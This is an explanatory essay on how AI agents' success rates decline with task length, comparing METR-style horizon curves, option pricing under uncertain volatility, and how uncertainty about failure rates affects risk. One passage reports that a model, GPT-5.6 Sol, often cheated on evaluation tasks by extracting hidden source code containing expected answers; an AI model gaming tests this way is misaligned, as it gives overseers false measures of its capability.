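The Weibull did not fit better than METR's log-logistic curve. The Weibull fit better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven, and the hierarchical analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. In March, METR (2026) reached a similar result by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting its outcomes from the rest. The Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic predicted about equally well. A log-logistic with one slope shared by all models predicted best, which suggests that the data are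 too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model. Small differences in k between models may also be noise.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the constant hazard as his default because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. He describes the models' values of k as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of the range that Hamilton gives for the leading models.

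Ord also notes that models have improved mainly by reducing the hazard at all times in the same proportion. The web version of his earlier essay, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), explains that only this kind of improvement lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor. Such an improvement agrees with METR's original finding that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. If the curve is a mixture, the simplest interpretation is that all tasks are easier for newer models in the same proportion, leaving the spread between easy and hard tasks as wide as before.

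Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so he expected its k to be as low as the human value. He was puzzled that the estimate was close to those of other models, and he suspects noise.

### How uncertain a 99% horizon is

Under a constant hazard, the ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 1/69. For a Weibull, the ratio is this value raised to the power 1/k. For a log-logistic, it is (1/99)^(1/β). The table gives horizons for several curves as shares of the 50% horizon.

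| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/3.1 | 1/69 | 6% |
| Gamma mixture with a = 1 | 1/4 | 1/99 | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 1/3.5 | 1/110 | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1/6.6 | about 1/1,160 | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 1/21 | about 1/93,000 | 31% |

For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, the 99% horizon is 104 seconds under a constant hazard, 73 seconds under the gamma mixture and 6 seconds under the Weibull with k = 0.6. The gamma mixture and that Weibull give almost the same success rate on eight-hour tasks, so results on long tasks would not help much in choosing between them. Hamilton's k values of 0.6 and 0.9 give 99% horizons that differ more than tenfold.

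Success on very long tasks depends on how many tasks have hazards close to zero. The 99% horizon depends instead on the few tasks with very high hazards. The gamma mixture with a = 1 has a finite mean hazard, so the probability of failing a very short task is roughly proportional to its length. The mixture behind a Weibull with k below 1 has an infinite mean hazard, with enough extremely hard tasks to keep the failure rate noticeable even on jobs of a few seconds.

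Ord's 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under the log-logistic, but this factor depends on which two curves are compared. A log-logistic that matches the k = 0.6 Weibull in both position and steepness at the 50% point has a slope of about 0.83. Its 99% horizon is about 1/250 of the 50% horizon, and the Weibull's is about five times shorter. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain, and the data do not justify more confidence.

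These formulas can give horizons far outside the range of observed task lengths. If people have a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and k is 0.37, their 99% horizon is about 0.06 seconds, whereas the shortest tasks in METR's suite take about one second.

Some failures may also be unrelated to task length. A person can misread even a trivial question, and a server can fail on any request. METR tried a version of its curve that caps success at 99.5% even on the easiest tasks, partly because research on human reliability suggests error rates of 0.5% to 1% on trivial ones. With that cap, the 99% horizon of the gamma mixture falls from 1/99 of the 50% horizon to 1/198. With a 99% cap, the horizon would be zero, because the success rate on any task, however short, would be below 99%.

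More data would help, but Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent ones. METR's regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring it would take many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR still expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same pace as those at lower reliability, which could be true even if nobody knows their present length to within a factor of ten.

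### Recovery, or easy and hard tasks

Hamilton interprets a k below 1 as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, and the lower human value as a sign that people do this better. On that view, developers should train agents to reduce their hazard during a task as well as overall. A mixture gives the same curve without any recovery. The agent may be just as likely to fail in its tenth hour as in its first, and the apparent improvement comes from comparing hard tasks with easy ones.

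A benchmark that runs each task once cannot distinguish these explanations, however many tasks it has. Its ten-minute and ten-hour tasks are different tasks, and it records only whether each run succeeded. Suppose the success curve is b/(b + t). This curve results if every task has the same hazard, 1/(b + t), which falls during the run. It also results if each task has its own constant hazard, drawn from the gamma distribution with a = 1. Both assumptions therefore give the same probability to any set of results.

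The hazard within each task could even be rising. Ord showed in 2023 that if hazards grow as a power of time, and their scale is uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum, the averaged hazard still falls in the long run. A falling curve is therefore compatible with an agent that becomes more likely to fail the longer it works on a task.

The two explanations make different predictions when an agent attempts the same task again. Suppose the 50% horizon is two hours and an agent has worked on a longer task for two hours without failing. Under both explanations, it has a 2/3 chance of getting through the next two hours. Suppose we then delete its work and restart it on the same task. If the hazard falls during each run, its chance of getting through the first two hours is 1/2 again. If tasks differ in difficulty, the chance is still 2/3, because the first run is evidence that this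 task is easy. Ord's *The Lindy Effect* makes the general point that repeated experiments on a single object could separate the two cases.

This leads to a test that needs only pass/fail results. If each task has a constant hazard, the probability that n runs of the same task all succeed, given that it has length t, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(e^{-\lambda t})^n\right] = \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda nt}] = S(nt).$$

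Six successes out of six on two-hour tasks should therefore be as common as success on a single twelve-hour task. If all tasks of the same length are equally hard, the probability of n successes in n tasks of length t is S(t)^n instead.

METR runs each task several times. According to its tracker, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tracker now lists six runs per task. If all tasks at the 50% horizon were equally hard, all six runs would succeed on only 1 task in 64, and all six would fail on another 1 in 64. The gamma mixture with a = 1 makes every success rate from 0 to 1 equally common at that length, so each of these outcomes would occur on 1 task in 7.

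The observed fractions, about a third, are far above 1 in 64, so tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for the agent. They are also well above 1 in 7. The fractions are approximate and the tasks vary in length, but a gap this large suggests that it is too simple to assume a constant hazard per minute within each task, even if the hazard differs between tasks. On many tasks, GPT-5 may either have what it needs or lack it, in which case length matters less.

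This is good evidence for a mix of easy and hard tasks, but it does not rule out recovery. Repeated runs at full length measure a task's total risk, but not when in the run the risk arises. To find that out, testers could score unfinished work at checkpoints, plant an error partway through and see whether the agent repairs it, or build versions of one task in several lengths. The last option is difficult because padding a task with independent pieces would not test the kind of long task METR has in mind. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because the later problems do not depend on the earlier ones.

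Errors in the task lengths also act as a mixing distribution. If a task listed at one hour really takes people two, its hazard per listed minute is twice its hazard per true minute. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. It models these errors with standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05 on a natural-log scale.

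A short calculation gives an idea of how much of the fall in the hazard they could explain. If Y is exponential with mean 1, Y/Z has a Weibull distribution. The variance of ln Y is π²/6 and that of the logarithm of the Weibull variable is π²/(6k²), so

$$\operatorname{SD}(\ln Z) = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt 6}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k^2}-1}.$$

This standard deviation is 0.62 for k = 0.9 and 1.71 for k = 0.6. If true task lengths vary around the listed ones as widely as METR's model of the errors implies, these errors alone could make a constant hazard look like k = 0.9, but not k = 0.6. For k = 0.6, even with errors as large as those in the researchers' estimates, the remaining standard deviation would have to be about 1.35, meaning that hazards typically differ from the central value by a factor of about four in either direction.

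Differences of that size between tasks are plausible. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Tasks in the main suite should differ less, because most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, but a factor of four is small by comparison.

### How far the measurements reach

METR's current suite (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. None takes more than 30 hours. The suite therefore has few tasks that a model with a 50% horizon near 30 hours usually fails, so the estimate of that horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve.

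Claude Opus 4.6, which led METR's rankings in March with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, shows how this can go wrong. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the estimated 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The actual failures on easy tasks had made the fitted log-logistic curve decline slowly, so it reached 50% later. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Reasonable alternative curves moved the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

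On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In late June, METR (2026) published three estimates of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, as it usually does at METR, the estimate is about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). If the runs with cheating are discarded, it is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and if they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

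METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, a far larger gap than the choice of curve produced for Opus 4.6. The two higher ones are also longer than the longest task in the suite.

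## How option pricing handles uncertain volatility

Since at least the 1980s, option pricers have averaged over an unknown parameter, volatility (σ), which measures how much an asset's price tends to move.

A *call option* gives its owner the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the *strike*, on a fixed date, the *maturity*. Suppose a share costs 100 today and a one-year call on it has a strike of 100. If the share ends the year at 130, the owner buys it for 100 and gains 30. If the share ends at 70, the owner lets the option lapse and loses only the price paid for the option. In general, the call pays S − K when the final price S is above the strike K, and nothing otherwise. Larger price swings make a call more valuable because they increase the possible gain without increasing the possible loss.

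### The Black-Scholes formula

Suppose a share trades at 100 and can only rise to 120 or fall to 80, and interest is zero. A call with a strike price of 100 then pays 20 or nothing. A trader can produce the same payoffs by borrowing 40 and adding 10 to buy half a share for 50. The half share will be worth 60 or 40, which leaves 20 or nothing after the trader repays the loan. The call must therefore cost 10 too. At any other price, someone could buy whichever of the call and this portfolio is cheaper, sell the other and keep the difference without risk.

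This calculation uses the size of the share's move but not the probability that the share rises. If the share could only go to 110 or 90, the trader would borrow 45, and the call would cost 5.

Black and Scholes extended this argument in 1973 to a share whose price moves continuously, with the trader constantly adjusting the number of shares held. They assumed that changes in the logarithm of the price are independent and normally distributed, with a constant volatility. Dufresne (2010), in *Stochastic Volatility and Option Pricing*, traces this model of share prices to work by Osborne in 1959. The resulting price of a call is

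$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2), \qquad d_{1,2} = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r \pm \tfrac12\sigma^2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}},$$

where S is now today's share price, T is the time to maturity in years, r is the interest rate, and N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d. With S = K = 100, T = 1, no interest and a volatility of 20%, the call costs 7.97.

The same price can be calculated as an average payoff, discounted for interest, using *risk-neutral* probabilities. These are the probabilities under which the share earns the interest rate on average. In the two-outcome example, each outcome has a risk-neutral probability of one half, so the average of the two payoffs, 20 and 0, is 10. Risk-neutral probabilities are used for pricing and need not match anyone's forecast.

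### Implied volatility and the smile

A trader can look up four of the five inputs to the formula but has to estimate the fifth, volatility. Traders can also work backward from an option's market price to the one volatility that makes the formula return that price, which is called the option's *implied volatility*.

If Black and Scholes's assumptions were true, all options on the same share with the same maturity would have the same implied volatility, because the share's volatility does not depend on the strike. In real markets, implied volatility varies with the strike, as Brigo (2002) explains in *The general mixture-diffusion SDE and its relationship with an uncertain-volatility option model*. A graph of implied volatility against the strike is often curved or tilted, and traders call it the *volatility smile*. They still use the Black-Scholes formula, but to quote prices, much as one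 might quote a bond's yield instead of its price.

### Averaging Black-Scholes prices

In Hull and White (1987), *The Pricing of Options on Assets with Stochastic Volatilities*, the volatility itself is random. If it moves independently of the share price, and investors neither demand nor pay a premium for bearing volatility risk, the price of a call is the Black-Scholes price averaged over the possible values of one quantity, the average variance up to maturity:

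$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[C_{BS}\left(\sqrt{\bar V}\right)\right], \qquad \bar V = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \sigma_t^2\,dt.$$

To see why, suppose we knew the whole future path of the volatility but nothing about the future share price. Because the two move independently, the logarithm of the final price would still be normally distributed, and its variance would be the total of the variances along the path. The Black-Scholes formula would then give the right price with √V̄ as the volatility. Since the path is unknown, the pricer averages the Black-Scholes prices over the possible paths. *Stochastic volatility* (Privault, 2026) also writes the price as an average of Black-Scholes prices with a random integrated volatility.

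In this example, the share costs 100, the option matures in one year and the interest rate is zero. The volatility is either 10% or 30% for the whole year, with equal probability. The table compares the resulting option prices with those for a volatility of exactly 20%.

| Strike | Price at 20% for certain | Price at 10% or 30% | Implied volatility of the second price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21.19 | 21.79 | 22.9% |
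| 100 | 7.97 | 7.96 | 20.0% |
| 125 | 1.48 | 2.23 | 22.9% |
| 150 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 25.5% |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 27.6% |

The uncertainty makes almost no difference to the price of a call with a strike of 100, but it makes a call with a strike of 150 nearly four times as expensive. With a strike of 100, the call is worth 3.99 at 10% volatility and 11.92 at 30%, and the average of the two is very close to the price at 20%. With a strike of 150, the call is worth only 0.0001 at 10% volatility, because the share has almost no chance of rising that far, and 1.49 at 30%. The average of those two prices is about 0.75, compared with a price of 0.19 at 20%.

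This is Jensen's inequality again, and the curvature has an exact formula. With no interest, the second derivative of the price with respect to volatility has the same sign as

$$d_1 d_2 = \frac{(\ln(S/K))^2}{\sigma^2 T} - \frac{\sigma^2 T}{4}.$$

At a volatility of 20% and a maturity of one year, this is negative only for strikes between about 98 and 102, where it is tiny. The price is therefore almost linear in volatility when the strike is near the share price, and curves upward elsewhere.

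The last column of the table is a volatility smile. It is lowest at a strike of 100 and rises on both sides, although the model's assumptions do not depend on the strike. As the strike moves further from 100, the 10% case contributes less to the price, and the implied volatility rises towards 30%.

Hull and White report that the Black-Scholes formula frequently overprices options, and increasingly so at longer maturities. The table seems to contradict this because it uses the average volatility, 20%, for the comparison. Hull and White's formula averages over variance, and the average variance here is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, which corresponds to a volatility of 22.4%. With that volatility, the Black-Scholes formula gives 8.90 at a strike of 100, above the mixture's 7.96. At a strike of 150 it gives 0.38, which is still below the mixture's price. So whether uncertainty about volatility raises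 or lowers an option's price depends partly on which single volatility would otherwise have been used.

The example also needs the volatility to stay the same all year. If it switched at random between 10% and 30% every day, the average variance over a year would nearly always be close to 0.05, and the Black-Scholes price at 22.4% would be almost exactly right. (A failure rate redrawn at every use loses its spread in the same way.)

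### When volatility risk has a price

Hull and White's average requires that volatility be independent of the share price and that volatility risk carry no premium. Independence often fails because shares tend to become more volatile as their prices fall. This correlation tilts the volatility smile, and Hull and White had to calculate prices for the correlated case numerically.

The premium is a problem because the hedging argument no longer gives a single price. If the share in the earlier example may move by either 10 or 20 in either direction, it can end at 80, 90, 110 or 120, and no combination of shares and cash matches the call's payoff in all four cases. Ruling out riskless profits shows only that the price lies between 5 and 10. If both sizes of move are equally likely and nobody cares about volatility risk, the price is 7.50. If investors will pay extra for an asset that gains value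 in volatile markets, the price is higher, as though the large move had a probability above one half.

Scott (1987), in *Option Pricing when the Variance Changes Randomly*, reached the same conclusion for continuous trading. A riskless hedge then requires the share and two options, but it does not determine a unique price because nobody can trade volatility itself. Scott therefore added an economic model of how investors price volatility risk. Without such a model, a pricer can infer the weights from market prices, but those weights combine investors' beliefs about volatility with the premium they require for its risk.

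### Lognormal mixtures

In the worked example, the final share price is *lognormal* at either volatility, meaning that its logarithm is normal, so its overall distribution is a mixture of two lognormals. Brigo, Mercurio and Rapisarda, in *Lognormal-mixture dynamics and calibration to market volatility smiles*, build a pricing model on mixtures of this kind. If the components have volatilities σ₁ to σₘ and weights λ₁ to λₘ, the price of a call is

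$$C = \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\, C_{BS}(\sigma_i).$$

A pricer can choose the weights and volatilities to fit the market smile, and the calculation takes hardly longer than Black-Scholes. When all the components have the same mean, the smile is symmetric in ln K around the share price, so the strikes of 80 and 125 have the same implied volatility in the table. Real smiles are often lopsided, and Brigo and colleagues also consider a shifted version of the model.

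Mixtures have an advantage at short maturities. *How to start a stochastic volatility process* (2026) points out that in the usual random-volatility models, volatility starts at one known level and moves continuously. It cannot move far in a few days, so these models give a nearly flat smile for options that mature very soon. A mixture with two starting levels of volatility gives a curved smile even for those options.

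The formula for C gives the distribution of the share price on a particular date, but not how the price gets there. Brigo describes two processes that lead to the same mixture. In the *uncertain-volatility* version, the volatility takes one of the possible values at the start and keeps it. In the *local-volatility* version, the volatility is a fixed function of the date and the current share price:

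$$\sigma^2(t,y) = \sum_i \Lambda_i(t,y)\,\sigma_i^2, \qquad \Lambda_i(t,y) = \frac{\lambda_i\,p_i(t,y)}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,p_j(t,y)},$$

where p_i(t, y) is the probability density of a share price of y on date t under component i. (Brigo also sets the component volatilities equal for a very short initial period, so that the process is well behaved at the start.)

The weights Λ have the form of Bayes's rule and are the probabilities an observer would give to each volatility after seeing only the date and the current price. In the two-level example, a share priced at 100 after one year has a 75% chance of having 10% volatility, and the local volatility is 17.3%. A share priced at 150 almost certainly has 30% volatility, so the local volatility there is very close to 30%. An article in the quantitative finance magazine Wilmott credits Jim Gatheral with the general version of this interpretation,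 in which local volatility reflects the expected variance at a given price in a model with random volatility.

### Options that depend on the path

Both processes give the same price for calls of every strike and maturity, but they can price other options differently. This is the main weakness of lognormal mixtures.

Call prices determine the distribution of the share price on each date. For example, a trader can buy one call with a strike of 149 and one with a strike of 151, and sell two with a strike of 150. The package pays 1 if the share ends at 150, less if it ends elsewhere between 149 and 151, and nothing outside that range, so its price reflects the risk-neutral probability of ending near 150. As the gap between strikes shrinks to zero, as Brigo notes, the second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike gives the whole probability density, apart from the discount for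 interest. But even call prices for every date don't determine how the share price on one date is related to the price on another.

Suppose a contract pays the amount by which the variance of the share's returns over the year exceeds 0.05. In the uncertain-volatility process, the variance is 0.01 or 0.09 with equal probability, so the contract pays nothing or 0.04 and is worth 0.02. In the local-volatility process, the variance also averages 0.05, but the volatility changes with the share price and stays strictly between 10% and 30%. The variance is therefore less spread out, and the contract is worth less than 0.02. A trader who had matched every call price could not tell from those prices which value was right.

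Barrier options raise the same difficulty. A *one-touch* option, as GlobalCapital's *Modelling The Volatility Smile* describes it, pays a fixed sum if the share touches a given level at any time before maturity. A one-touch that pays 100 if the share reaches 150 within a year costs 3.5 if the volatility is exactly 20%, and 7.2 if the volatility is either 10% or 30% and stays there all year. A local-volatility process can give a different price from this uncertain-volatility process even when their call prices are identical. For options on the FTSE index of British shares, the article puts the difference between its smile model and Black-Scholes at as much as 10–15% of the payout, though this is one trade article's figure for one model.

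Averaging can also misprice a contract whose owner has a decision to make later. Suppose an investor has the right to buy the one-year call with a strike of 100 for a price of 8, shortly after the start of the year. If the volatility is 10%, the call is worth 3.99 and the investor declines. If it is 30%, the call is worth 11.92 and the investor gains 3.92. Averaging over the two cases gives the right a value of 1.96, which assumes that the investor knows the volatility when deciding. If it is still unknown, the call is worth 7.96, less than the price of 8, so the right is worthless. Pricing such a contract requires a model of how quickly the investor learns the volatility, which a set of weights does not describe.

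Elie Ayache argues that matching the prices of simple options is a separate task from modelling the smile's future behaviour correctly. The two versions of the mixture can produce very different future smiles. In the uncertain-volatility process, the smile disappears as soon as traders know which volatility applies, because the Black-Scholes assumptions hold from then on. In the local-volatility process, the future smile depends on where the share price has gone. Ayache proposes also using the market prices of barrier options, options that start on a future date and other path-dependent contracts.

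Other researchers also fit their models to such prices. *Introducing two mixing fractions to a lognormal local-stochastic volatility model* (Lee, Owens and Zhu) uses two adjustable parameters where earlier models had one. The model still reproduces the prices of simple options and fits one-touch prices significantly better, although calibration takes about three times as long. *Capturing the smile* (Johnson and Lee) fits a mixture of whole models to simple options, barrier options and cliquets (chains of options that start one after another) at the same time. These methods work only where such contracts trade often enough to have reliable prices.

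### Errors about errors

A pricer who replaces a volatility of 20% with "10% or 30%" still assumes that the 10-point error is exact. In *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past*, Taleb (2012) considers a normally distributed variable whose standard deviation is an estimate, and asks what happens if the error in that estimate has an error of its own, and so on without end.

With one layer of error at a rate of one fifth, a standard deviation of 1.5 becomes 1.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. The variable is then about seven times as likely to exceed 6. As with the call with a strike of 150, this happens because raising the standard deviation increases the probability of a distant event much more than lowering it by the same amount reduces it.

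For N layers with the same error rate a, Taleb multiplies the standard deviation by either 1 + a or 1 − a at each layer. If j of the N errors are upward, the standard deviation is σ(1 + a)^j(1 − a)^(N−j), and the density of the outcome is

$$f(x) = 2^{-N}\sum_{j=0}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\,\phi\!\left(x;\ \sigma(1+a)^j(1-a)^{N-j}\right),$$

where φ(x; s) is the normal density with standard deviation s, centred on the mean. The next table applies this formula with five layers. It shows how many times more probable an outcome becomes beyond 3, 5 or 10 of the original standard deviations.

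| Error rate at each layer | Beyond 3 | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.017 | 1.16 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 146 | about 1 trillion |

The first entry is easy to check because, when the errors are small, the five layers act like a single error with variance Na², or 0.0005. Multiplying half this variance by the second derivative of the tail probability with respect to the standard deviation gives an increase of 1.7%.

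The largest ratios are for events that were almost impossible to begin with. Under a normal distribution, an outcome beyond 10 standard deviations has a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, and a trillion times that is still less than 1 in 100 billion. Most of the increase comes from the shape of the distribution rather than its larger variance. Five layers of 10% uncertainty raise the variance by only 5%. A normal distribution with that variance would make an outcome beyond 5 standard deviations 1.9 times as probable, while the layers make it 146 times as probable.

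With N layers and a constant error rate a, the variance is σ²(1 + a²)^N, which grows without limit as layers are added. Taleb points out that this happens even at an error rate of 0.01%, though doubling the variance would then take about 69 million layers. If the error rates decline quickly enough from one layer to the next, the variance stays finite and the tails are only moderately heavier than those of a normal distribution. The result therefore depends on the error rates at layers for which nobody has data, and Taleb thinks a forecaster who stops at some layer should state that choice as an assumption.

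The formula also depends on what each error applies to. Taleb introduces the second layer as an error in the first error rate, which would make the standard deviation σ(1 ± a(1 ± a)). But the general formula multiplies the standard deviation by a new factor at every layer, giving σ(1 ± a)(1 ± a). If every error applied only to the error rate before it, then with a = 10% the standard deviation could never be more than about 11% away from σ, even with infinitely many layers. The variance would stay bounded, and an outcome beyond 5 standard deviations would be about 4.9 times as probable as with a fixed σ, with either two layers or a thousand. Adding layers of error makes the tails heavier in both versions, but extremely heavy tails require errors that keep compounding on the volatility itself.

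Any number of layers still produces a single mixing distribution over the standard deviation. The spread of that distribution is what matters, and a pricer could choose an equally wide one without using layers. The argument is most useful as a reason to suspect that one's first choice of distribution is too narrow.

Taleb and Cirillo (2025) argue more broadly in *The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox* that this regress inevitably thickens the tails of a forecast, even when past data look thin-tailed. They conclude that the future is "structurally more extreme than the past", and call this the Forecasting Paradox. They say in the abstract that it has direct implications for AI safety, risk management and scientific modelling.

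The formulas support giving a forecast heavier tails than a normal distribution with the estimated standard deviation. They do not show that the world itself will become more extreme. Taleb made a similar distinction in 2012, writing that he did not believe rare events were more probable, only that uncertainty raised the payoff from betting on them. Applying the result to an AI system would first require specifying which quantity has an uncertain scale and explaining why errors in that scale should compound.

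## Where the mathematics of the comparison fails

Uncertainty about volatility makes extreme price moves more likely, but it does not follow that uncertainty about a failure rate makes failure more likely. Someone who has read Taleb and Cirillo's claim that thicker tails have direct implications for AI safety could easily draw that conclusion, because volatility and the failure rate are both uncertain parameters.

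Uncertainty about a failure rate can raise the probability of failure, leave it unchanged or lower it. The conclusion that uncertainty raises the probability is therefore wrong as a general rule but right in some cases, so we need to find which step of the argument fails.

### Only extreme moves become more likely

The claim about volatility is correct as long as it is limited to extreme outcomes. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the mechanism as fattening the tail of a normal distribution by making its variance random. Because the total probability is still 1, any probability added to the tails must come from the rest of the distribution.

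A short calculation shows where the change of sign occurs. If a price move is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability that it exceeds K is 1 − N(K/σ). The second derivative of this probability with respect to σ has the same sign as

$$\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^2 - 2.$$

The probability is therefore convex in σ only when K is more than √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations from the mean. If σ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the probability of exceeding 1 is 15.4%, compared with 15.9% when σ is exactly 1. Uncertainty about σ makes this moderate move slightly less likely.

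### A failure rate is already a probability

The argument fails because volatility and the failure rate are different kinds of parameter. Volatility sets the width of a distribution, and a pricer has to apply a function to convert it into the probability of a particular price move. Uncertainty about volatility matters because that function is curved. A failure rate needs no conversion because it is already the probability of the event.

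Its closest counterpart in finance is the price of a *digital option*, which pays 1 if the share ends above the strike and nothing otherwise. With no interest, that price equals the risk-neutral probability that the share ends above the strike. For a share at 100 and a one-year option with a strike of 150, the price is 1.7% of the payout at a volatility of 20%, 0.002% at 10% and 6.7% at 30%. A trader who thinks volatilities of 10% and 30% are equally likely therefore arrives at 3.3%, about double the price at 20%.

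Now suppose the trader is uncertain about the probability itself and thinks it equally likely to be 0.7% or 2.7%. The average is 1.7%, the same as if the trader were sure of 1.7%. Moving the two values further apart by equal amounts doesn't change the average.

The same is true of one trial of an AI system, where the predicted probability of failure is the mean of p. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) point out in *Confidence*, a paper on safety assessment, that if an assessor's distribution for the failure rate were symmetric, narrowing it would not change the mean. In line with this, nuclear guidance quoted by Strigini and Wright specifies the mean as the value to compare with an acceptance criterion in most regulatory applications.

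The original argument would also apply to the success rate, which is uncertain too. If uncertainty about a parameter were enough to make the corresponding event more likely, success and failure would both become more likely, and their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

### At least one failure

When several trials share one failure rate, uncertainty about that rate lowers the chance of at least one failure, whereas the argument predicts an increase. The refund agent, whose failure rate is either 0.1% or 10%, had an 18.6% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses, compared with 66.6% for an agent known to fail at the mean rate.

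Strigini and Wright call it a fallacy, in this context, to equate more uncertainty with more risk. They report that several people, including reliability experts and psychologists, found such results surprising, and in some scenarios felt that the implications for decisions were wrong. The mistake could affect a licensing decision if, for example, a regulator agrees on a mean failure rate with a developer and then asks for wide intervals around it as a precaution.

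Strigini and Wright prove that the reversed sign can fail too, when a system has two components that must both work and the assessor's uncertainty about one is linked to uncertainty about the other. Suppose an agent relies on a search tool, and the assessor knows that one of the two fails 10% of the time and the other never fails, but not which is which. Each has a mean failure rate of 5%. Putting those means into the formula gives a 9.75% chance that a given use fails, but the true figure is 10%. Uncertainty raises the risk here because whenever one component is better than expected, the other is worse.

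### Joint failures and high failure counts

The option intuition works much better for joint failures, which become more likely as the failure rate spreads around a fixed mean. One way to see why is to ask what the first failure reveals. After a single failure, the probability that the next trial fails too is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = m + \frac{v}{m},$$

where m and v are the mean and variance of p before testing. For the refund agent this is 9.2%, up from 1.09%. If the rate were known exactly, the first failure would not change the prediction at all.

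Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses models in which an AI catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection fail. He argues that under epistemic indifference, when the evidence favours no particular value, structural relationships between the layers make the probability of catastrophe higher than one might first think. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let there be four layers, each with a mean failure probability of 50%. If the four probabilities are unknown but unrelated, the chance that all four layers fail is 1/16, however uncertain each probability is. If the layers share a single unknown failure probability, uniform between 0 and 1, the chance is 1/5. The increase requires the layers' failure rates to be linked.

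For counts between "any" and "all", the direction depends on how high the count is. The probability of at least r failures in n trials, as a function of a shared rate p, has a second derivative with the same sign as

$$(r-1) - (n-1)p.$$

The second derivative is zero for a single trial, so the function is a straight line. It is negative for at least one failure in several trials and positive for failure on every trial. For at least r failures in n trials, where 1 < r < n, the curve bends upward at low failure rates and downward at high ones, and the curvature changes sign at p = (r − 1)/(n − 1). This is like the change at √2 standard deviations for volatility.

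For 100 uses and a mean rate of 1.09%, a small spread around the mean lowers the probability of at least one failure and of at least two, and raises the probability of at least three or any higher count. The refund agent's spread is too large for this rule to be reliable, because its two possible rates can lie on opposite sides of the point where the curvature changes. The assessor then has to calculate the mixture, as in the earlier table of failure counts, where the probabilities happen to change in the same directions as they do for a small spread.

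*Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2019) gives an example that shows both effects. It starts with a Poisson distribution for the number of events and adds layers of uncertainty about the mean. The result is, at least approximately, a *negative binomial* distribution, which risk managers use for credit losses because it allows for occasional very large numbers. The table compares the two distributions when the expected number of failures is 1 and the uncertain mean has a gamma distribution with a = b = 1.

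| Number of failures | Mean known to be 1 | Mean uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| At least 2 | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| At least 3 | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 | 0.4% | 3.1% |

The last row supports Taleb and Cirillo's warning that people who ignore such uncertainty underestimate extreme outcomes. But the first row shows that the same uncertainty also makes a period with no failures more likely.

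### Uncertainty upstream of the failure rate

The intuition can also be right for a single trial if the assessor calculates the failure rate from the uncertain quantity, as engineers often do. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. Engineers treat the wind as random, but they have to estimate its long-term statistics from historical data, so the distribution they use is itself uncertain.

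As a simple case, suppose an AI controller keeps a machine stable unless a disturbance exceeds 3, and the disturbances are normal with mean zero. If their standard deviation, or scale, is 1, the controller fails with probability 0.135%. If the scale is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, the probability of failure is

$$\tfrac12\left[1-N\!\left(\tfrac{3}{0.8}\right)\right] + \tfrac12\left[1-N\!\left(\tfrac{3}{1.2}\right)\right] \approx \tfrac12(0.009\%) + \tfrac12(0.621\%) \approx 0.315\%.$$

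This is more than twice the probability at a scale of 1, and the reason is the same as for volatility. (Taleb's example with an estimated standard deviation of 1.5 also has this structure.)

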